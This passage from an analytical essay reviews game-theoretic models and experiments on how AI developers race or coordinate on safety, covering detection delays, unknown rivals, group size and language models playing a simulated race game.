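Even when news travels faster, each firm still has a reason to delay stopping, because the second to stop can earn a little more while its rival stands still. Economists call this a war of attrition. A firm can earn this extra profit only until it learns that its rival has stopped, so the profit shrinks as the detection delay gets shorter, while continuing to race harms both firms at a steady rate. Fudenberg and Koh prove, under a condition on payoffs late in the race, that once detection is fast enough, the firms overshoot the upper bound by an amount comparable to the average detection delay.

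### When a rival may never stop

In the last part of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm is also unsure what kind of rival it faces. Each firm is rational with probability *p*. Otherwise it is what Fudenberg and Koh call a "crazy type", which never stops. Both firms know *p*, but neither can see the other's type.

Suppose the average delay is two units and the other numbers are as before. A rational firm that stops first gets 3.243 if its rival is rational, because the rival follows when it hears the news, and 0.741 if the rival never stops. This is at least as good as racing forever if

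3.243*p* + 0.741(1 − *p*) ≥ 1.176

which holds when *p* is at least 17.4 percent.

The firms could instead plan to stop together at a fixed time, which gives each of them 10 if both are rational. The temptation is then to carry on until news arrives that the other has really stopped. A firm that waits in this way gets 5.455 if its rival is rational and 1.176 if it is not. Stopping on time is at least as good as waiting if

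10*p* + 0.741(1 − *p*) ≥ 5.455*p* + 1.176(1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be only 8.7 percent or more.

When the level of trust *p* is below 8.7 percent, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium and disaster is certain. Between 8.7 and 17.4 percent, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which they race forever, and the paper leaves open which one occurs. Above 17.4 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a rational firm that expected it would do better to stop first.

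Even then, only partial coordination is guaranteed. In the paper, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most (*ℓ̄*/*ℓ*)², where *ℓ* = *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds that a rival is rational and *ℓ̄* is the value of these odds at the upper threshold. This bound is 4.4 percent if *p* is 50 percent, but 71 percent if *p* is 20 percent. It also does not cover races that include a firm that never stops. When each firm has an even chance of being rational, three pairs in four include at least one such firm, and those races end in disaster whatever the other firm does.

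Faster detection changes the two thresholds in different ways, as the next table shows.

| Average delay before a firm hears of a stop | No firm ever stops if *p* is below | Every equilibrium involves some stopping if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 units | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1.25 units | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 units | 7.9% | 7.9% |

The last column falls because a firm that stops first gets an answer sooner. The middle column rises at first because a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation, and a plan to stop together fails if each firm prefers to wait. With delays shorter than about 1.1 units, the region with both outcomes disappears and the two thresholds merge.

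A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore worsen outcomes even when a larger one would improve them. If firms put the chance of a rational rival at just over 8 percent, stopping together is an equilibrium when the average delay is three units. Every equilibrium is a race to disaster when the delay is between about 2.3 and 0.56 units, but not when it is shorter.

The thresholds are this low because disaster in the example is both likely and extremely damaging. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, with a delay of two units, rational firms would race forever whenever *p* was below 38 percent. The example's numbers also violate the paper's stated assumption that the discount rate exceeds the growth in profit when both firms advance, but the formulas used here don't seem to depend on it.

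### Developers that can slow down and speed up again

AI companies can restart a training run, so irreversible stopping is a strong assumption. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* drops it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can choose any speed between zero and a maximum, and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the maximum speed. There is a risk of disaster only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, so two firms that advance exactly as fast as safety research face no risk. The paper calls this "pacing" and developing at full speed "racing".

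A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Let *r* be the discount rate and λ the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race as costly as it is under the actual, possibly rising one. Starting level with each other and with safety, the firms get these payoffs per unit of current profit:

Pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

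Racing together: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is at least as good as racing if λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is lower, permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium, because either firm could guarantee itself the racing payoff by racing.

Racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher level of danger, λ = (1 − g)α. A firm that slows down while its rival always races gives up its own growth but gets no relief from the rival's progress. If both firms slow down, each gets that relief, so the first cutoff contains α − β and the second only α. Between the cutoffs, both pacing and racing are equilibria. The range is wider when a rival's progress does more harm.

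With the paper's values of α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 0.400 and racing together 0.345, so both firms prefer pacing together. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. In one of the paper's illustrations, a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up, less than the 0.345 it gets from racing at once.

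Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The theorem compares these two strategies and does not rule out other equilibria, although the abstract says that "only pacing survives".

The conditions under which racing is the only outcome are stricter. When λ is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't pace forever, but they might still find some other arrangement, such as letting one build a lead and later the other. To exclude every such arrangement, Fudenberg and Koh also require

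r + λ > (α² + β²) / (α − β)

With α = 2 and β = 1, the right side is 5, so a discount rate of 5 is high enough for the theorem to apply but 3 is too low. Firms that care little about distant profits won't wait for their turn to lead. In the paper's model, when firms are patient enough and the hazard lies between the cutoffs, taking turns can even give both firms more than pacing does.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because a firm that races gains less ground on one that keeps pace with safety. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from safety, a racing equilibrium remains possible when the hazard rises slowly enough with that distance, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can race.

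The paper's last extension concerns models that companies use internally before they release them. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. The firms can agree to pace, and to race if either sees the other depart from the agreement, but a firm that cheats builds a lead before its rival notices. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the paper's formula gives about 0.61 units as the longest lag at which the agreement holds. At a hazard of 0.7, the limit falls to about 0.20. Racing is an equilibrium at any lag.

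Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside a company could shorten this lag, which supports the step that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in September. The apparent conflict with the double effect in *Racing to Ruin* arises because the two papers study different kinds of news. Fudenberg and Koh's evaluators reveal that a firm has sped up, so its rivals can respond sooner. In the earlier paper, the news is that a firm has stopped, and a firm that distrusts its rival is tempted to wait for that news. Evaluators may therefore help more to keep an existing commitment than to start one among companies that distrust each other.

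### What more laboratories do to a race

Gan studies how adding one laboratory changes a race among any known number of identical laboratories. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

A laboratory accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard, added up over the whole period, by enough. With *N* laboratories, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a number κ that measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, the required reduction is

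N*r* + κ(N − 1)π

The first term contains *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term reflects competition for the prize. Under a rule that binds all laboratories, a month's delay would be worth accepting for a reduction of just *r*, because one of them would win the prize whatever their speed.

| Laboratories | Required reduction in hazard for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capabilities | Probability of catastrophe |
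|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 points | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 points | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 points | 95% | 81% |

(A point of hazard here is 0.01, which is slightly less than one percentage point of probability when the total is small.)

These results assume that an extra laboratory adds no danger if all laboratories keep the same research share, so each one contributes less of the total danger. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure to race peaks at three laboratories and then declines. In Gan's calibrated cases, total risk still rises as the number of laboratories grows from one to five, because more laboratories could cause a catastrophe.

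Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of players. In the model, each player chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more powerful, which helps to win a prize, but a catastrophe destroys everyone if the least restricted technology crosses an unknown threshold. Polborn opens with the example of Manhattan Project physicists who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

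A player that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the risk for all, including itself, and its own share of that risk does not shrink when there are more players. But the more rivals it has, the less a small advantage improves its chance of winning. Suppose that the gain from winning is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and that the odds of winning are proportional to power. Restraint is then hardest to sustain with two players: for a given level of restriction to be an equilibrium, a further loosening of 1 percent must reduce the chance of survival by at least 0.024 percent with two players, but only 0.014 percent with six.

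Whether more developers make a race more dangerous therefore depends largely on how their risks combine. In Polborn's model only the most reckless developer matters, while in Gan's every developer adds to the danger. Polborn's assumption seems better suited to a single discovery that turns out to be dangerous for whoever makes it, and Gan's to accidents that could happen independently in any laboratory.

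### Why unequal players choose the same restrictions

Polborn lets players value victory differently, but proves that they all choose the same restrictions in any equilibrium without randomisation. A player with tighter restrictions than the most reckless player could loosen them to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding any risk, because the most reckless player's restrictions already determine the risk.

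Polborn's players have names and different preferences, and the model would allow them to act differently, so their identical behavior is a result rather than an assumption. In a Poisson game, the analyst assigns a shared strategy to players of the same type because nothing distinguishes them.

Polborn's argument probably depends on the number of players being known. A cautious developer that does not know how many rivals exist may have none, in which case its own restrictions determine the risk. That possibility would give it a reason to keep its restrictions tighter than a reckless developer would, so different types of developer could choose different levels of restriction.

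The game can have several equilibria, even though all players choose the same level of restrictions in each. Placing no restrictions is always an equilibrium, because a player that tightens its restrictions alone only reduces its chance of winning. Whether a more cautious level is also an equilibrium depends only on the player that values winning most. If a small technical advantage is nearly certain to decide the contest, no cautious level is an equilibrium, even when every player values victory far less than it fears catastrophe. When there are several equilibria, Polborn cites Jack Hirshleifer's argument that the best one is a natural point to coordinate on, and notes that it is the only one that remains if the players move one after another.

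### One laboratory's restraint

A pledge by one company is the easiest test of whether restraint spreads. In Gan's baseline, three laboratories each devote 50 percent of their computing power to capabilities, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one laboratory cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the share a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve.

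For small changes, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each laboratory has without winning it, where *N* is the number of laboratories. This is always true with two laboratories, but the prize must be more than three times that value with three laboratories and more than eight times with four. Restraint can therefore be a strategic complement in a small field and a substitute in a larger one. The theorem that selects one outcome from private estimates requires that joining become more attractive as others join, and a developer that does not know the size of the field may not know whether that condition holds.

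Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every laboratory. At the coordinated pace, another month's delay would have to remove 8.3 points of hazard to keep a laboratory from speeding up, but it removes only 0.25. The situation is therefore more like a prisoner's dilemma than a coordination problem. This conclusion depends largely on the assumption that laboratories choose their research shares once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can respond to each other over time, and they can sustain pacing without outside enforcement if the danger is great enough. Gan acknowledges that strategies which respond to rivals could change the results.

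Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research created. In practice, laboratories release findings late and incompletely, and foreign rivals can read them, as could any developer the others don't know about.

The White House accord leaves each laboratory free to choose its research share, so in the model the three laboratories race as fast as before. Its audits could still reduce risk by leading the laboratories to do more safety research. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. This assumes that the laboratories respond by putting the other 75 percent into capabilities, and the probability would fall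 further if they did not. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. The model does not measure how well the audits would work.

### How far the percentages depend on the calibration

A common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75.0 to 5.8 percent in the baseline, and from 53.6 to 4.1 percent with the higher safety share. These are results for a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates of the actual risk.

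The 75 percent is an input, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example is the source of the 18 months that a race takes to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capabilities, then sets how strongly they compete for the prize so that this is an equilibrium. We therefore can't use the model to predict how fast laboratories would race.

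Changing the inputs moves the racing figure a lot and the coordinated figure much less.

| Change to the baseline | Racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 5.8% |
| Probability at full speed set to 25% | 25% | 3.8% |
| Racing laboratories assumed to spend 25% on capabilities | 66% | 5.8% |
| Prize half as large a share of the industry's value | 49% | 5.8% |
| Full-speed race lasts 36 months | 75% | 4% |

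The model fails if a full-speed race lasts less than about 13 months or has a probability of catastrophe below about 12 percent, because no strength of competition then makes the assumed research share an equilibrium.

The low figures for a common rule also depend on laboratories cutting capability research almost to zero and taking 69 months to make the same progress. Governments and investors may not be willing to wait that long. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe would still be 47 percent. The finding that one laboratory acting alone achieves much less than a common rule looks more robust than any of the percentages, at least when laboratories cannot respond to each other over time.

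### An unknown type and an unknown number

In other models of AI races, the uncertainty is about what rivals can do. Polborn describes a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of how the safety level that teams choose depends on whether they know their own strength or their position in the race. According to Fudenberg and Koh, a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studies how incomplete information about capabilities affects investment in safety. The next table sorts the models above by what a developer does not know about its rivals.

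| Model | Number of developers | Doubt about rivals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Racing to Ruin*, immediate news | Two | None | Between two bounds, sometimes several |
| *Racing to Ruin*, delayed news | Two | Action | Several if news is slow, and always a finite race in the stationary example if it is fast |
| *Racing to Ruin*, possible crazy type | Two | Type and action | Only racing, both outcomes, or some stopping |
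| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two | None, or action if there is a lag | Racing, pacing or both |
| Polborn | Any known number | None | Often several, always including no restrictions |
| Gan | Any known number | None | One symmetric equilibrium reported, uniqueness not proved |

The number of developers is not random in any of these models. The nearest substitute is the firm that may never stop, which is equivalent to a committed outsider with a share *s* equal to 1 − *p*.

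A unanimity coalition is harder to sustain with more developers, because any of them might refuse to join, but not knowing exactly how many there are adds little further difficulty. Suppose again that staying out is worth 0.6, so a strategic developer joins only if there is at least a 60 percent chance that nobody else stays out. With two known developers, joining can be an equilibrium as long as the share of committed outsiders is no more than 40 percent. With six known developers, the limit falls to 9.7 percent, and with a Poisson number averaging six, it is 8.5 percent.

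Uncertainty about the number of developers does more harm when developers wait to see others join before joining themselves. Suppose each developer has a one-in-seven chance of being a committed outsider, who never joins, and all the strategic developers join. If there are known to be six developers, each initially sees a 46 percent chance that all five others will join. This rises to 86 percent after four have joined and to 100 percent after the fifth. In a Poisson game with a mean of six developers, the chance that nobody stays out is 42 percent and does not change as others join, because the number who join carries no information about the number who stay out.

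In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm has only one rival, so learning whether that rival has stopped tells it whether the danger is over. If firms also feared that unknown developers might be racing, they could no longer conclude that the danger was over when the known rival stopped. They would have less reason to wait for confirmation, but they would also gain less by stopping first, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

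Developers also escape the bad outcome differently in the two kinds of game. In the critical-mass coalition, staying out stops being an equilibrium for strategic developers only if there are committed joiners. In *Racing to Ruin*, a rational firm can take on that role itself by stopping irreversibly, because a rival that learns of this knows it has a partner. This works only if the rival knows that the firm exists and can find out that it has stopped. A secret project that stopped quietly would reduce the danger but give no one else a reason to stop.

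## What experiments show about group size and coordination

Where the theory allows several outcomes, experiments can show what people do when they play such games for money. Ioannou and Makris tested the coordination game described earlier, in which players pay a fee for a prize that they receive only if enough others pay too. Hillenbrand and Winter (2017), in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, summarise an early version of the experiment as finding that uncertainty about the number of players did not affect cooperation. This is consistent with the theory, which allows the same rate of paying in both cases if the game has several equilibria whether or not the players know how many they are. The finding suggests that not knowing the number of players does not by itself discourage people from paying.

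### Volunteering in groups of unknown size

Hillenbrand and Winter's experiment resembles the incident-reporting system that any one developer can build for everybody. At the University of Bonn, 438 subjects each played once. If at least one member of a group volunteered, every member received €10. Each volunteer paid €4 or €5, depending on the treatment. Subjects chose a probability of volunteering, rather than yes or no, by deciding how many of the 100 balls in a virtual urn should be blue.

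Some subjects knew that their group had three members. The others knew that three group sizes, averaging three, were equally likely, and they learned the actual size only after deciding. The predictions in the table are for the equilibrium in which everyone volunteers with the same probability.

| Possible group sizes | Predicted, cost €4 | Predicted, cost €5 | Observed, both costs |
|---|---|---|---|
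| 3 | 36% | 29% | 41% |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 39% | 31% | 53% |
| 1, 3 or 5 | 58% | 39% | 61% |

Uncertainty about group size increased volunteering, as predicted. At the observed rates, somebody would volunteer in about 80 percent of groups when the size was known, 88 percent when the range of possible sizes was narrower, and 85 percent when it was wider.

This result differs from the earlier example with six developers, in which a Poisson number made each of them slightly less likely to build the system. The difference comes from how Hillenbrand and Winter formed the groups. They drew one group size for a whole session and divided the subjects into groups of that size, so a subject was as likely to be alone as to be in a group of five. If they had drawn a size for each group separately, taking part would have been evidence of being in a large group, as it is in a Poisson game. With sizes of 1,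 3 or 5 and a cost of €4, the equilibrium probability of volunteering would then have dropped from 58 percent to 31 percent, which is below the probability for a group known to have three members.

The experiment therefore fits an established company better than a start-up, because an established company's presence in the field tells it little about how many rivals it has. A start-up that takes its own existence as evidence of many rivals has less reason to volunteer.

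Subjects also departed from the theory. The narrower range of group sizes should have made almost no difference, but it produced more than half of the total increase. The further increase with the wider range was only weakly significant. Raising the cost from €4 to €5 should have reduced volunteering by 7 to 19 percentage points, but volunteering fell only from 53 to 51 percent. Only 7 percent of subjects chose a probability within five points of the equilibrium.

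Subjects who thought it more likely that nobody else would volunteer were less willing to volunteer themselves, even though a volunteer is most useful when nobody else steps forward. Answers to a separate question about the other players' choices showed the same pattern. Hillenbrand and Winter suggest that people may follow a norm of doing their share if others do theirs.

If players care only about money, volunteering is a strategic substitute in this game, but many subjects treated it as a complement. If developers did the same, even a coalition that needs only one member might have several self-fulfilling outcomes. The payoffs alone would then be a poor guide to whether a commitment has an equilibrium selection problem.

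Uncertainty about group size seems to do more harm when a group needs several contributors. Hillenbrand and Winter cite a 2004 experiment by Winton Au, in which players decided one after another whether to contribute and cooperated less when they did not know the group size. They attribute the difference from their own result to Au's groups needing more than one contributor. This agrees with the earlier calculations for developers, where a random number of developers did little damage to a coalition of one but made a coalition of five impossible.

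Contributions can also add up gradually instead of having to reach a threshold. In *Population Uncertainty in Voluntary Contributions of Public Goods*, Kim studies the case where each further contribution adds less than the one before. Theory predicts that contributions will then be higher when the number of players is random than when it is fixed at the same average, and Kim's experimental results match this prediction. Hillenbrand and Winter cite a 2016 draft by Kim for the opposite result when every contribution adds the same amount. Whether uncertainty about group size raises or lowers contributions therefore appears to depend on how much an additional contribution adds.

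### How large a share must join

In *Viable Nash Equilibria*, Kim, Min and Wooders (2024) tested a critical-mass coalition in which players know the size of the group. The 150 subjects played in groups of 10 or 20. A subject who joined received €8 if enough others joined and nothing otherwise. A subject who stayed out received a lottery ticket that paid €8 with probability 0.5 or, in one treatment, 0.75. Because every outcome is either €8 or nothing, a subject's attitude to risk should not matter, and the chance of winning the lottery serves as *v*, the payoff from staying out.

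Each subject made four decisions with different requirements and learned nothing about the results in between. The table gives the percentage that joined.

| Others needed in a group of 20 (of 10) | Group of 20, *v* = 0.5 | Group of 10, *v* = 0.5 | Group of 20, *v* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (2) | 95 | 97 | 98 |
| 8 (4) | 90 | 93 | 82 |
| 12 (6) | 72 | 70 | 50 |
| 16 (8) | 43 | 37 | 29 |

When a coalition needed eight others, 90 percent of subjects joined in groups of 20 but only 37 percent in groups of 10. Critical-mass coalitions were thus much easier to form in larger groups, as the selection theorem of De Sinopoli and colleagues also predicts. But when the requirement grew in proportion to the group, group size made no detectable difference. As with the free-riding coalitions, it matters whether a commitment needs a fixed number of members or a fixed share of the industry.

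The results can also be compared with van Damme and Carlsson's rule, under which a player treats every possible number of other joiners as equally likely. With *v* = 0.5 and a group of 20, the rule selects joining when four or eight others are needed, and staying out when 12 or 16 are needed. But 72 percent of players joined when 12 others were needed, and they were right to, because at that rate of joining a player has about an 86 percent chance of finding enough partners.

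Subjects were sometimes too optimistic about joining. With *v* = 0.75 and 12 others needed, half of them joined, but at that rate a member has only an 18 percent chance of success. The rule correctly predicts that higher requirements and a better outside option discourage joining, but it predicts that people will stop joining sooner than they do. One reason may be that the screen had the option to join already selected, so a subject could join by clicking "Continue".

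The equilibrium in which everybody randomises is a much worse forecast. For a group of 20 with *v* = 0.5, it requires players to join about 19 percent of the time when they need four others and 81 percent when they need sixteen, but subjects did nearly the reverse. Kim and colleagues also find that critical mass, the measure that Kalai and Kalai use to rank equilibria, predicts the effect of a higher requirement but not of *v*. In groups of 20 where each subject needed 12 others to join, raising *v* from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced joining from 72 to 50 percent, although the critical mass stayed the same.

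None of these coalitions needed everyone to join. The closest was the group of ten, in which a member who joined needed eight others to join too, so the coalition could tolerate one holdout. Only 37 percent joined, so it would almost never have succeeded. That result is discouraging for a pause that allows for a single holdout, though the subjects could not talk to one another or see who had joined.

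### Games in which one player can spoil the result

In the minimum-effort game, each player chooses an effort level, and the lowest effort in the group determines what everyone gains. It resembles a unanimity coalition, because one player who holds back spoils the result for the rest. De Sinopoli and colleagues cite experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) and by Weber (2006) as evidence that group size affects which equilibrium people reach in this game. They also cite Arifovic and co-authors (2023) on bank runs. A bank run is closer to a critical-mass coalition, because a depositor can safely leave money in the bank as long as enough others do. These experiments concern the actual size of a group, not players' beliefs about a size that none of them observes, which are the subject of the selection theorem.

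*The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) reports an experiment that more closely resembles a binding safety commitment. Groups facing a public-goods problem could create an institution that changed the rules, for example by enforcing a commitment to cooperate. Earlier experiments had found that having this option helps small groups. But when group size increased from four to eight or twelve, groups almost never created the institution.

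In a draft of the same study, Detemple and Kosfeld report that larger groups are about 45 percent more likely to fail when members have similar preferences. They attribute this partly to the voting rule, and also find that people who had declined to take part were less willing to change their minds in larger groups. Six companies signed the White House accord, which falls between the group sizes at which these institutions form and those at which they almost never do. Whether a binding agreement forms may therefore depend heavily on how many more developers it would have to include.

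### A race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 participants, recruited online, who played companies in a technology race. Each participant faced one competitor and chose between "safe" and "unsafe" development in every round. Unsafe development moved the company forward one and a half steps instead of one, and it paid more in each round whatever the competitor did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

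The company that had advanced furthest won a prize of 100 units, or half of it in a tie. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk *R* of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han first analyse the race by assuming that each company either always acts safely or always acts unsafely. They base the expected payoffs on the average race length of nine rounds.

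| | Competitor always safe | Competitor always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − *R*) | 68 × (1 − *R*) |

Two safe companies tie, and each gets 50 from the prize plus 1 per round for nine rounds. An unsafe company facing a safe one wins the whole prize and earns 2.4 per round, unless it suffers a setback.

Both companies being safe is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − *R*), so *R* must be at least 0.515. Both being unsafe is an equilibrium if 68 × (1 − *R*) is at least 5.4, so *R* must be at most 0.921. Between these values, both outcomes are equilibria and the companies face a coordination problem. The treatments with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent are in this range.

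Given these payoffs, a company facing a maximum risk of 60 percent should be safe only if it thinks its competitor is at least 68 percent likely to be safe. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a 3 percent chance is enough. A company with no idea what its competitor will do should be safe only if the maximum risk, *R*, is above about 66 percent. Risk dominance therefore selects the unsafe equilibrium when the maximum risk is 60 percent and the safe one when it is 90 percent.

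Participants did not behave this way. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. The rate was 64 percent when the maximum risk was 10 percent, a treatment that Fernández Domingos and Han added after seeing how people behaved in the other two. They had preregistered the predictions that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60 and that attitudes to risk would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither.

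### Copying the competitor

The two-strategy analysis doesn't let a company respond to its competitor. A company could instead be unsafe in the first round and then copy its competitor's previous move. Against a competitor that is always safe, this company wins by half a step at almost no risk, so always being safe is no longer part of an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

With maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, both companies play unsafe throughout in the remaining equilibria. At 90 percent, the only symmetric equilibrium is for both to start safe and then copy each other, which keeps both safe throughout. If a company using this strategy meets an unsafe one, it switches to unsafe after one round and stays half a step behind, so it loses the race but avoids the winner's risk.

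Conditional strategies therefore also imply a sharp fall in unsafe play between 60 and 90 percent. In Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, successful strategies spread by imitation. The model fits the human data best when imitation depends only slightly on success and players often try strategies at random. This suggests that noise explains more of the participants' behavior than the equilibria do.

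The data are noisy but show some patterns. In one of the main regressions, the odds that a participant chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a competitor's unsafe choice. The corresponding effect in the preregistered regression was smaller and just short of statistical significance. The pattern also came from an exploratory analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading it as proof that one choice caused the next. But it is consistent with the finding that people volunteer more when they expect others to.

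The experiment gives only limited support to the idea in the paper's title, that developers take risks mainly because they are falling behind. After a round in which both companies had chosen safe development, the leading company was less likely to choose unsafe development, but this result is statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full regression. When a participant had just chosen unsafe development, the estimate reverses, and being ahead is associated with more unsafe choices.

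The experiment also cannot distinguish a critical-mass coalition from a unanimity coalition, because it has only two companies and any coalition must include both. A setback in the experiment harms only the winner, whereas the danger that AI developers say they want to avoid would affect everyone.

### Language models in races with up to five companies

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in the same race, in some cases with three to five companies. In races between two companies, the models differed far more from one another than the human treatments did. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for humans. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54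 percent, but individual humans varied much more in how they played than most of the models did.

It is unclear how well language models understand the race. Before interpreting any choices, Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race in only 22 percent of cases and expected payoffs in only 17 percent. The seven models compared with humans did not include this one and may do better, but a sensible-looking choice does not prove that a model has followed the game.

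With three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as having a large appetite for risk, it did so 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Without that description, GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development 84 to 87 percent of the time in every position. Pham and colleagues find no steady trend as the number of companies grows, and they do not claim to have isolated the effect of adding a company. These results are therefore weak evidence about how human executives would respond to more rivals.

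### From laboratory groups to large companies

Laboratory subjects are mostly strangers who play for a few euros, whereas the largest AI developers know one another, employ lawyers, leave public records and will deal with one another again. Not all of these differences make cooperation easier.

*Group size and common value public goods* (2026) reports an experiment in which each player had private information about how valuable contributions were and could send the group a non-binding message before deciding. Players had a reason to exaggerate, and did so more often in larger groups, but messages still increased the frequency of efficient contributions at every group size. Public statements by the heads of AI companies may work similarly, so they could help even if rivals discount some of what they hear.

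Repeated interaction does less to sustain cooperation in larger groups. Martinez-Martinez and Normann ran repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of different sizes, keeping the main payoffs constant so that players needed the same patience for cooperation to be an equilibrium at every size. Cooperation still fell as groups grew, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. It also fell sharply when players could choose from a continuous range of actions instead of just cooperating or not. A promise to develop AI more slowly leaves developers a similar range of choices, which suggests that a rule with a clear limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, would be easier to sustain.

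Companies can use a contract that takes effect only when enough of them have signed. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, subjects who joined gave up their lottery ticket even if the coalition failed, which probably made them more reluctant to join than a company with such a contract would be. But members still have to reach an agreement before they can enforce it, and in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment the larger groups almost never enforced commitments, even though they could.

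When signatures are public, companies can see who has already signed, although they may still doubt that the signatories will comply. Laboratory results on anonymous groups therefore seem more useful for predicting the first few signatures, or the behaviour of start-ups that rivals cannot identify, than for predicting whether a sixth known company will sign after five others have.

Some laboratory results do not carry over even to ordinary workers. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) studied more than 2,000 people in an online labour market. They expected team size to affect volunteering, as it had in previous research, but found no effect. Workers volunteered more when they believed that others were volunteering, even when the extra effort was highly inefficient. Further experiments showed that the nature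 of the task also mattered.

People tended to follow others in both the field experiment and the laboratory, but the effect of group size did not appear in both. It is hard to know whether company boards share this tendency to follow. A board can hire people to calculate its interests, and it answers to investors who may not care about doing their share. But when the best decision depends on what rivals will do, even a board that cares only about profit has a reason to follow them.

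Nobody seems to have tested the selection theorem for Poisson games directly. An experiment could use Kim and colleagues' game with a random number of players and give each subject a slightly different estimate of the expected number. If the theorem describes behaviour, most subjects should switch from staying out to joining at about the same estimate, and publicly announcing the expected number should make their choices harder to predict.
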